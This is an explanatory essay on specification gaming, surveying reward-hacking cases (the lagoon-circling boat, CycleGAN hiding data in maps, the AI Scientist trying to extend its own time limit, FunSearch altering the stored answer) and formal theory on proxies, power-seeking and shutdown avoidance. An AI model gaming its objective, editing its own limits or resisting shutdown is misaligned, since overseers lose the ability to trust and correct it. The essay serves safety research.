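# How the Breadth of an Objective and Freedom of Action Together Affect the Risk of Specification Gaming

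## What is specification gaming, and what do breadth and latitude mean?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal terms of an objective while missing its purpose. In a well-known case, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course. The agent learned to circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

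The researchers wanted an agent that finishes races. This was their true objective, meaning what a designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. They gave the agent the game score to maximise instead. The score was a proxy, which is the objective an optimiser is given in place of the true one. Any difference between the two is misspecification. OpenAI treats such proxies as the usual case, since designers often cannot capture exactly what they want and use an imperfect substitute that is easy to measure. Human approval can also be a proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but not more accurate.

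Many writers call specification gaming "reward hacking". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, uses the two names interchangeably. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns to exploit during training, and "deployment-time specification gaming" for unintended behaviour once people are using the model. Goal misgeneralisation is a related but different failure. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This was not specification gaming, because the agent failed at the stated objective as well as the intended one.

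Discussions of specification gaming use a few terms from reinforcement learning, the method used to train the boat. An agent is anything that perceives an environment and acts on it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes how such an agent observes its situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds comes to act in ways that bring more reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy set is all the policies open to the agent. In CoastRunners, it contained policies that finish the race and policies that circle the lagoon, and circling scored higher.

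Let Π be the policy set, P(π) the proxy score that a policy π earns, and T(π) its value under the true objective. Training searches Π for a policy with a high P(π), and the designer gets whatever T(π) that policy has. The outcome can therefore depend on how far P departs from T, what Π contains, and how thoroughly training searches Π.

### Scope and coverage

"Broad" can describe an objective's scope or its coverage. Scope is how much of the world, and over how long a time, the agent must affect to meet the objective. Coverage is the share of what the designer cares about that the proxy measures. The office-cleaning robot used as a running example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference.

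| Scope | Low coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One desk, this evening | The robot's camera detects no mess on the desk at six o'clock | The desk is clean at six o'clock, the cup is intact and the papers are still there |
| The whole building, all year | No camera in the building detects a mess on any day | The building stays clean, the furniture stays intact, and nobody loses belongings or working time |

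A designer can change the scope and coverage of this job independently. The robot can game both low-coverage versions with the tricks that Amodei and colleagues listed, such as disabling its own vision or covering a mess with something opaque. Limiting the job to one desk doesn't prevent this, because the robot can still put a cloth over that desk.

Low coverage also causes damage without any trick. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else in it. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, even when going around would take very little extra effort. They classified this as a "negative side effect", separate from reward hacking, but traced both to a wrong objective.

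The word "broad" can also be confusing because it sometimes refers to missing criteria rather than scope. In *Specification gaming*, an influential account from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call a specification "too broad" when it leaves out some of the designer's criteria. Their example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The task was narrow in scope, since it involved only two toy blocks, but its specification didn't cover everything the designer wanted.

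### Action latitude

Action latitude is an optimiser's freedom to choose how it pursues its objective. It depends partly on which actions are available. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated a cleaning agent in a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a disposal bin. The agent has six actions: four moves, a vacuum action that picks up dirt or empties it into the bin, and a cover action that lays a rug over dirt. The proxy objective is a sensor's count of cells that do not look dirty, while the true objective is the number of deliveries to the bin. Osei hand-wrote two policies, one that covers dirt and one that delivers it to the bin, and ran both on 20 random layouts. The covering policy reached the sensor's maximum of 24 every time and delivered nothing. The delivery policy averaged 23.9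 on the sensor and delivered an average of 3.6 units of dirt. Osei then trained an agent on the sensor's signal, using a single fixed layout, and its final policy covered dirt twice and delivered none.

How precisely a system can control its output matters too. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2017 finding about CycleGAN, an image-translation system trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into the original photographs. A plain map holds too little information to rebuild a photograph. The system met the objective anyway by writing the missing detail into the map as variations in pixel values too faint for a person to see. Black dots on a white roof came back perfectly in the rebuilt photograph, although the map showed flat grey at that spot. A system limited to a few flat colours would have had far less room to store that detail.

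For software agents, latitude depends largely on tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes access (the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection) from permissions (its authorisation to do particular things, such as run code or make payments). Latitude also depends on how many steps the agent can take. For example, a boat with only enough time to pass each target once would gain nothing by waiting for the targets to reappear.

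Designers usually know a system's nominal latitude, the set of actions they have listed as allowed, but its effective latitude, the range of outcomes the agent can reach by combining those actions, is much harder to know. If Osei had deleted the cover action, the agent could still have picked up a piece of dirt and carried it until time ran out, because the sensor stops detecting dirt as soon as the agent picks it up. Osei identifies this as a second exploit, and it uses only actions that proper cleaning requires. Because the agent can carry only one unit at a time, deleting "cover" would have cut the largest possible gap between sensor gains and deliveries from four units to one.

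In that toy world anyone can work out the remainder by hand, but this is harder in a physical system. In a 2002 experiment that Dharna and colleagues include, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best-scoring designs, to set the switches on a circuit board. The task was to produce a steady oscillation at 25 kilohertz without capacitors, the components that normally regulate the timing, which the researchers had withheld. One circuit did not oscillate stably but earned a near-perfect score by acting as a radio receiver. The tracks on the board worked as an antenna, and the circuit amplified signals from nearby computers that happened to look stable over the two milliseconds in which the scoring function sampled them. Nobody had listed receiving radio waves as an available action, but the algorithm could make it possible just by setting switches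 because there were computers near the board.

A similar gap appears when an agent can edit its own limits. The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit on running code. In one case, after its code ran too long, it tried to change the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster.

Even the nominal latitude can be vague for language-model agents, which act in steps through tools such as a command line or file editor. According to *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), task descriptions in ordinary language do not list every permitted and forbidden action. In the paper's version of the word game Wordle, for instance, the agent is told to follow the rules of the game but is not forbidden to read other files, and solution files are deliberately left where it can access them.

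Counting an agent's actions also doesn't measure what each action does. Amodei and colleagues imagined an agent with a single button that cuts electrical power to a million houses. The agent can only press it or not, which is about as small an action space as possible.

### Latitude and optimisation power

Latitude is the range of things an agent could do, while optimisation power is how thoroughly the agent, or the process that trains it, searches those possibilities for a high proxy score. They are easy to confuse because increasing either can reveal a new exploit.

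In NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game, a stronger search may have led to specification gaming even though the available actions stayed the same. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent, trained with extra rewards based on a language model's judgement of progress, that succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, far more than earlier methods. The agent stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mould, and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes every monster on the screen change its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the environment recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had the same moves and faced the same check, but did not find this exploit. The researchers suspected that their extra rewards had produced a stronger search. This is a guess, and the extra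 rewards also changed what the agent was learning from, so the case does not cleanly isolate the effect of search.

An agent with weak search can also game its objective. In Osei's gridworld, the exploit is to cover the dirt, which takes one action, so random exploration finds it quickly. To deliver the dirt, the agent must find it, pick it up, travel to the bin and empty it there. An agent that explores only a little will tend to find the exploit first.

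Work on AI risk makes the same distinction under other names. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a system's capabilities (what it can do under ideal conditions) from its affordances (the resources its surroundings offer) and its permissions (what it is authorised to do with them). Autonomy is different from all three. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that some philosophers tie autonomy to the range of actions open to an agent, its "degrees of freedom", but they themselves define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Under this definition, an agent with a hundred tools has little autonomy if it must ask before using any of them.

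### Flawed rewards and under-constrained environments

Dharna and colleagues sort cases of specification gaming into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, so the agent follows the intended rules but is rewarded for the wrong thing. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is under-constrained, and the agent uses a glitch or omission to get around the challenge. The usual fix is to change what the agent is rewarded for in the first case, and to repair the bug or enforce the missing rule in the second.

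Both kinds occurred in a research environment built on the strategy game StarCraft II. Its designers used a flawed reward that gave agents credit for damaging enemy units, including their shields, even though some units' shields grow back. The agents learned to let those shields recover and then damage them again, instead of finishing the enemy off. In other early experiments, without these intermediate rewards, the agents discovered that if they left the area in which the researchers' software controlled them, the game's built-in AI took over and fought quite competently for them. The objective in those experiments, winning the battle, was sound, but the environment was flawed.

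But the designers closed that second hole by changing how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues remark that they would have classed the same behaviour as an exploit of the reward if the fix had been to penalise agents for letting the built-in AI take over. They had similar trouble classifying a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever on an endless playing field. The researchers who ran that game added both boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area, so the case could have fitted either category. Dharna and colleagues therefore call the line between the two kinds "fuzzy". The reward and the constraints together specify the task, and a designer can often repair a fault in one by altering the other. Dharna and colleagues interpret the boat race in the same way. The boat would probably not have learned to go in circles from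 the same score if the targets had been arranged slightly differently or there had been no lagoon, so nobody could have found the fault by inspecting the reward alone.

### A fault of the objective, or of objective and freedom together?

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to misspecification of the intended task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, which is working as it should. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error that a weaker one would miss, so accurate specification matters more as algorithms improve. Taken strictly, this view implies that limiting an agent's actions can reduce gaming without correcting its cause, the error in the objective.

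Krakovna and colleagues do not quite hold the pure form of the claim, because their "task specification" includes the choice of training environment as well as the reward. They describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, and they count this as misspecification because it rested on false assumptions about the simulator's physics. With the term used this broadly, the claim is nearly true by definition, because anything the designer failed to rule out counts as an error in the specification. To make the claim testable, one has to hold the proxy and the true objective fixed, change only the policy set, and see whether the amount of gaming changes.

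The rival hypothesis is that gaming requires both a flawed objective and the freedom to exploit the flaw. Both hypotheses allow that a perfect objective is safe with any amount of freedom. They differ on imperfect objectives, which the rival hypothesis predicts will be harmless in some policy sets and harmful in others. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives this view formal support by showing that whether a proxy can be gamed depends on which policies one considers. There is also informal support from practice. Alex Novikov worked on FunSearch, a DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions by writing programs. He told Dharna and colleagues of his impression that asking a language model for executable code is particularly prone to reward hacking, probably more so than asking for more restricted kinds of object. In one instance, the system found the correct answer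 in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

The choice between the two views matters most when a designer suspects that an objective is wrong but cannot say where. If freedom of action contributes to the risk, removing a tool may lower it before anyone finds the error, whereas if the fault lies only in the objective, the designer has to keep looking. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives similar advice about the larger danger of losing control of AI systems. Because researchers do not yet agree on which capabilities are dangerous, it recommends limiting affordances and permissions to those strictly necessary for the task. Dharna and colleagues are less hopeful about such constraints. They conclude from their cases that designers can rely on constraints less as an optimiser becomes more capable.

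## Is a narrow objective safer than a broad one?

A narrow objective tends to be safer if "narrow" means limited in scope, and more dangerous if it means low in coverage. Mathematical models support the claim about coverage fairly directly. The case for limiting scope relies more on informal argument and has a known gap, because an agent can put unlimited effort into a very small job.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

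*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one leaves less for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person can change the world only through a robot, whose proxy objective includes J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot keeps raising its proxy score until it reaches the maximum, or forever if there is no maximum.

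If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute and score higher, so the state would not be final. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) quotes a similar point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the others to extreme values.

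Suppose we divide 10 units of a resource among four attributes, and true utility is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. Each additional unit given to an attribute then adds less utility than the one before. The proxy is the same sum, but over only some of the attributes.

| Attributes the proxy counts | Final division of the 10 units | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 6.32 |
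| Three | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33, 0 | 5.48 |
| Two | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 4.47 |
| One | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 3.16 |

The harm can come after an initial gain in true utility. Suppose each attribute starts with one unit and the other six units are unused, which gives a true utility of 4. A robot whose proxy counts two attributes might first split the unused units between those two. The division is then 4, 4, 1 and 1, and true utility is 6. If the robot next moves the last units out of the two attributes it ignores, its proxy score rises from 4 to 4.47, while true utility falls from 6 to 4.47. A designer who checked only halfway through would think the proxy was working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a content recommender whose proxy counted advertising revenue and engagement quality but left out content diversity and community well-being. Utility rose at first, levelled off and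 then fell, and it ended in a loss whichever two of the four attributes the proxy counted.

With square roots the damage is limited, because losing an attribute removes only the utility it was contributing. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no such limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u.) Diminishing returns to each attribute and some technical conditions are enough to ensure this. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must have a minimum so low that things become terrible before the attribute reaches it. Optimizing any fixed proxy that omits such an attribute will then eventually push utility below any chosen level.

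Replacing the square roots with logarithms makes the example meet these conditions, because the logarithm of an amount falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. A proxy that counts three of the four attributes now does unlimited damage, as does a proxy that counts only one. The value of partial coverage therefore depends heavily on how much harm the worst omission can cause. For example, an objective that includes 99 of the 100 things people need protects them little if the missing one is breathable air.

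The result depends on attributes competing for resources. If an attribute takes no resources to maintain, the robot gains nothing by lowering it, so leaving it out of the proxy may be harmless. The model also assumes that the robot never stops optimising.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant. If the proxy matches true utility when those attributes are fixed, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. In the square-root example, the robot would stop at 4, 4, 1 and 1, with a true utility of 6 instead of 4.47. Its proxy still counts only two attributes, so the improvement comes entirely from limiting which states the robot may move to. But the robot would have to leave undisturbed a large number of things that nobody has listed, a problem that penalties on side effects are meant to avoid.

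Their other remedy is to let the person revise the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a wasteful robot could destroy much of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny proxy gain before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices unmentioned attributes only to increase mentioned ones. The person can then steadily improve the outcome by always naming the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. The robot must also change the world only a little between checks, and must not interfere with the person's ability to revise its objective.

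The two remedies work better together. Starting from 4, 4, 1 and 1, the person can name one large attribute and one small one and have the robot hold the others constant. The robot then divides the pair's five units evenly, giving 2.5 to each. Repeating this with the other pair brings true utility to 6.32, the best possible, even though the proxy never includes more than two attributes at once.

### How much must a safe objective contain?

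If nobody will revise an objective later, the designer has to put enough information into it at the start. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derived the minimum amount a safe objective needs if it judges outcomes instead of actions. In their model, an objective is safe if a fully capable agent pursuing it stays above a chosen threshold. That threshold is no higher than what an agent could achieve while knowing nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes.

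Marklund and colleagues' lower bound is the product of two quantities. The first grows with the information needed to specify a safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the agent would need on its list, since any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent, an outcome is an entire future history of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. In their hypothetical example, a coding agent maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

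The basic theorem makes the very strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes into clusters and letting the agent generalise perfectly within each one. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, because a cluster should be about as hard to reach as any single outcome in it. This seems doubtful for broad clusters. For example, "the grid keeps running and nobody touches the safety settings" covers a vast number of possible histories, and a competent agent could bring about one of them in almost any environment. If a designer can describe acceptable results this way, the second quantity shrinks to almost nothing. Such descriptions are probably easier to write for small jobs than for large ones, which is one argument for limiting scope.

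### The case for bounded tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, is the best-known advocate of giving such systems limited jobs. *Task (AI goal)*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by optimising a limited region of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips.

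Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* applies the idea to artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as wide-ranging as a person's. It compares a system that carries out limited orders one at a time with one that pursues long-term goals autonomously. Describing how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but it may be much easier than describing everything that people value. The system can also ask its user about ambiguous orders, and because each order is limited, designers can limit the system's powers to what the current job requires. *Superintelligence 14*, part of a reading group's summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, describes a related proposal called "domesticity", in which an AI's goals limit what it wants to interfere with.

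Bounded tasks have drawbacks too. The people giving the orders keep a great deal of power, and Arbital warns that this may tempt them to misuse it. In the comments on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system would soon become impractical if it needed human instructions for every medium-term or long-term decision. He preferred systems that predict what instructions a person would give, and thought the restriction added relatively little safety given how much it limited the system. Yudkowsky replied that making a burrito with few side effects is probably much easier than predicting everything people would think about the consequences. They disagreed mainly about how hard it is to specify a small task safely, and neither had a working system that could settle the question.

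### Endless effort on a small job

A goal can look bounded and still reward unlimited effort. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considered an AI instructed to make one million paperclips and then stop. A reasonable AI would never be completely certain that it had succeeded. It could have miscounted, for example, so each recount would add a little expected utility, and nothing in the goal makes it better to stop.

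Arbital illustrates the same problem with the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which must fill a cauldron with water. The objective gives 1 point if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full at one o'clock and 0 otherwise. Its scope is tiny and its maximum score is easy to reach. But the broom maximises its *expected* score, which is the probability that the cauldron is at least 90 percent full at that time. If another bucket raises that probability from 99.9 to 99.95 percent, the expected score rises by 0.0005, so the broom will pour it in even if the workshop floods.

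Low coverage contributes to this failure. The broom floods the workshop for a gain of 0.0005 because its objective gives no weight to a wet floor. Even a modest penalty for flooding would outweigh that gain and prevent this particular excess. Soares, who uses the same story, identifies both the missing terms and the maximisation of expected score as difficulties. In his account, maximisation makes an apparently limited goal open-ended, so even small errors in the objective can have large effects.

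Deadlines help only partly. *Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group, suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil would reduce the incentive to build infrastructure. A broom with an hour to fill a cauldron would gain nothing from starting a pumping station that takes a year to build. But it may still pour water until the deadline, and its objective doesn't count any effects its methods have afterwards. Arbital notes that the broom could destroy the world after its one o'clock deadline without losing anything.

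The broom could instead accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success, carry it out and stop. According to Arbital, this is a bounded task as far as anyone can tell, but flooding the workshop would also satisfy the rule. Part of the system might also be open-ended, such as a process that tries to make memory use as efficient as possible.

Limiting the total reward does not guarantee good behaviour either. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested artificial agents that earned reward by reducing an internal drive modelled on hunger. If the drive starts at 10 and ends at 2, the agent has collected 8 in total, whatever happened in between, and its total can never exceed the drive's starting level. Other researchers had proposed bounded rewards as safer because they give less incentive for extreme actions. In more than one task, however, the agents engaged in wireheading, which means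 they manipulated the reward signal directly instead of doing what it was supposed to encourage. A cap limits how much an agent can gain by gaming, but it does not make the intended behaviour the easiest way to earn reward.

### How a wide objective can widen an agent's latitude

An objective's scope can also affect how much freedom of action an agent seeks. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for many large, long-running projects, so an agent with such a project may have reason to secure them whatever its final goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents the first formal theory of it for reinforcement learning.

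They used Markov decision processes, which are models in which an agent moves among a set of states and receives a reward in each. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the future matters: at 0 the agent considers only the next state, and at 1 only its average reward over an unlimited future. They then defined the power of a state s as the agent's ability to achieve many different goals from there:

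POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent pursuing R could collect starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being there, and the fraction keeps the total on a fixed scale. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With n such places, the power is n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds power, but less than the one before.

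The theorems also concern what optimal agents do. Suppose an agent that maximises only its long-run average reward can either let someone shut it down, which leaves it in one final state forever, or keep running and settle in any of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. In 18 of them, one of the three running states has the highest reward, so the agent avoids shutdown. With 999 running states, it would avoid shutdown in 99.9 percent of the assignments. Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state but staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. When they say that "most" reward functions favour seeking power, they are counting the ways of rearranging rewards among states, not estimating which rewards designers are likely to choose.

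The theorems require a particular symmetry, in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. They also assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and a policy that is exactly optimal. The result about shutdown further assumes that γ equals 1, which means the agent ignores temporary rewards and its objective has unlimited scope in time. At the other extreme, when γ is 0 and the rewards of all states follow the same random distribution, an agent in the main example is equally likely to prefer the branch with many options and the branch with few. The shutdown theorem therefore applies poorly to an order to clean one desk this evening, although an agent given that order could still resist being switched off before it finished, or while it kept rechecking the desk.

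Keeping options open is not always harmful. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent moving through a room would tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because that would limit what it can do later. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Does this apply to trained agents?

Critics object that the agents people train are not optimal policies for randomly drawn rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments and that designers try to specify good rewards instead of picking them at random.

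Turner and Tadepalli's later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, does not assume that trained agents are even approximately optimal. Their argument depends on whether a decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect it towards different outcomes. If the procedure can be directed to each of a thousand outcomes as easily as to one other outcome, most settings will lead to one of the thousand. This can hold even for procedures that make many mistakes.

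The assumption about random goals has proved harder to remove. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) start from the fact that training rewards an agent only in the situations it meets, so many different goals could explain the behaviour it learns. They show that changing such a goal can make the agent avoid shutdown in a new situation while leaving every reward it received in training the same. They then assume, as what they call a simplification, that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. If training instead tends to produce simple goals, or goals close to what the designer meant, we can't infer much about which goal the agent will have from the number of compatible goals that favour power.

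Some philosophers also doubt the wider argument. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates the claim that certain resources would help with many goals from the claim that intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires and finds more specific tendencies, including biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving their desires. The first bias resembles the broom's reason for adding another bucket.

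Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea using a more general model that does not assume goals are rewards added up over time. He concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this often does little to predict what an agent will do, because many options cannot be ranked by how much power they give. For example, a software agent might have to choose between internet access and permission to make payments. Each allows things the other does not, so predicting the agent's choice requires knowing its goal. Tarsney finds that the prediction is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that option would serve almost any goal better than the alternatives.

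## Can limiting an agent's choices make a flawed objective safe?

Limiting an agent's choices can make a flawed objective safe, but researchers have proved this only for special sets of choices, and a limit can rule out the best outcomes as well as the bad ones. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved the main results in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (also titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*). They asked whether any switch between two available policies would raise the score on the proxy, the flawed objective being optimised, and lower the true value. They made no assumptions about which policies training would pass through, because nobody can reliably predict its route or where it will stop.

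Let P(π) again be the proxy score of a policy π, and T(π) its true value. A proxy is hackable on a policy set Π if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′)

If Π contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable on Π. Ties do not count as reversals, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to two policies that differ in true value. A proxy is always unhackable if it is trivial (it gives every policy in Π the same score) or equivalent to the true objective (both rank the policies in the same order). Neither kind helps a designer much, because a trivial proxy gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another, and a designer with an equivalent proxy has already solved the specification problem. Other unhackable proxies would be more useful, and whether any exist depends on Π.

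### A robot with three rooms to clean

In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a household robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The true rewards for the three rooms are [1, 1, 1], but the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, so the proxy rewards are [1, 0, 0].

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy score | True value |
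|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 1 | 2 |
| Attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy score from 0 to 1 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1. The proxy is therefore hackable when the robot can choose any set of rooms to clean.

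Now suppose the robot may clean at most one room, which leaves only the first four rows of the table. The attic is the only remaining choice with a positive proxy score, and no other remaining choice has a higher true value, so there is no reversal. The proxy is now unhackable, even though it still ignores two of the three rooms. However, the limit also lowers the best attainable true value from 3 to 1.

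If the robot always finds the highest proxy score, the limit doesn't help and may lower the true value. With every combination of rooms allowed, such a robot cleans the attic and perhaps other rooms too, for a true value of at least 1, but with the limit it gets exactly 1. The limit only prevents losses during training, such as when the robot starts with a policy that cleans the bedroom and kitchen and then switches to cleaning the attic instead.

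The owner could instead keep all the combinations and improve the proxy. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom, [1, 1, 0], is unhackable because any set of rooms that beats another on it leads by at least 1 point, and the kitchen can offset at most 1 point. Skalse and colleagues give an informal rule that a designer can safely leave things out if they are worth less in total than any one of the things kept.

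They add in an appendix that they see no simple rule that covers every case, and it is easy to find an exception. Suppose a proxy correctly counts two rooms worth 3 and 2 but leaves out a third worth 1.5. Although the omitted room is worth the least, the proxy still ranks some choices in the wrong order. It scores cleaning the first room alone at 3 and cleaning the other two at 2, but their true values are 3 and 3.5. If a proxy correctly values the rooms it counts, it can make this mistake exactly when the omitted rooms are worth more in total than the smallest gap between two different proxy scores. Here that gap is 1, so an omission worth 1.5 is too large.

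Ignoring small differences can cause the same problem. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that scores each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

### Why randomising brings the problem back

Now suppose the robot can also toss a coin to decide what to do, while still cleaning at most one room. If it cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails, it averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective. If it always cleans the bedroom, it scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective. Switching from the bedroom to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the true value, so the original proxy is hackable again. The improved proxy, [1, 1, 0], is also hackable, because switching from the kitchen to the coin toss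 has the same effect.

Skalse and colleagues proved that something similar happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their proof uses visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state s and an action a is the number of times the agent can expect to take that action in that state, with later occasions counting for less:

F(s, a) = the expected sum of γ^t over all the times t at which the agent takes action a in state s

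As before, γ sets how much the future matters. The agent earns a reward R(s, a) on each of those occasions, so the value of a policy is the sum of the rewards multiplied by the visit counts:

Value = the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions

For example, suppose a robot's policy has visit counts of 4 for cleaning the kitchen and 2 for cleaning the attic, with rewards of 3 and 1 per visit. The policy's value is 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14. Because value is linear in visit counts, raising the kitchen count by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the value, whatever the attic count is.

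We can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each objective as a direction in which value increases. Suppose there are two coordinates, x and y, the proxy is x, and the true objective is x + y. From any point with room to move on all sides, an agent can add 0.01 to x and subtract 0.02 from y, which raises the proxy score by 0.01 and lowers the true value by 0.01. Such a step is impossible only if the proxy is constant or points in exactly the same direction as the true objective, as 2x + 2y does.

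A set of policies is open if an agent can slightly adjust the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any way, and stay inside the set. Skalse and colleagues showed that these adjustments reach every nearby combination of visit counts that the environment permits. So if a policy set contains an open set, however small, and the true objective is not constant, every unhackable proxy on that policy set is either trivial or equivalent to the true objective.

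The set of all policies contains an open set, as do the set of policies that score within some small margin of the best possible and the set of policies that take one preferred action 99 percent of the time in each state. The result therefore still applies if a designer rules out bad policies or very random ones.

A shorter argument works for agents that can toss a weighted coin once at the start and then stick to one policy. If the proxy is unhackable and neither objective is constant, one policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. Suppose a third policy's proxy score equals the average from following the best policy 30 percent of the time and the worst policy otherwise, while its true value equals the average from following the best policy 70 percent of the time. An even mixture of best and worst then has a higher proxy score than the third policy but a lower true value.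 To avoid such a reversal, the two percentages must match for every policy, which means both objectives rank all policies identically.

This theorem needs fewer assumptions than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on omitted attributes, which requires diminishing returns and competition for resources. The robot's rooms do not compete for resources, since the robot could clean all three. But the theorem's conclusion is also weaker, because it shows only that a harmful switch exists, not that training will make that switch or that the loss will be large.

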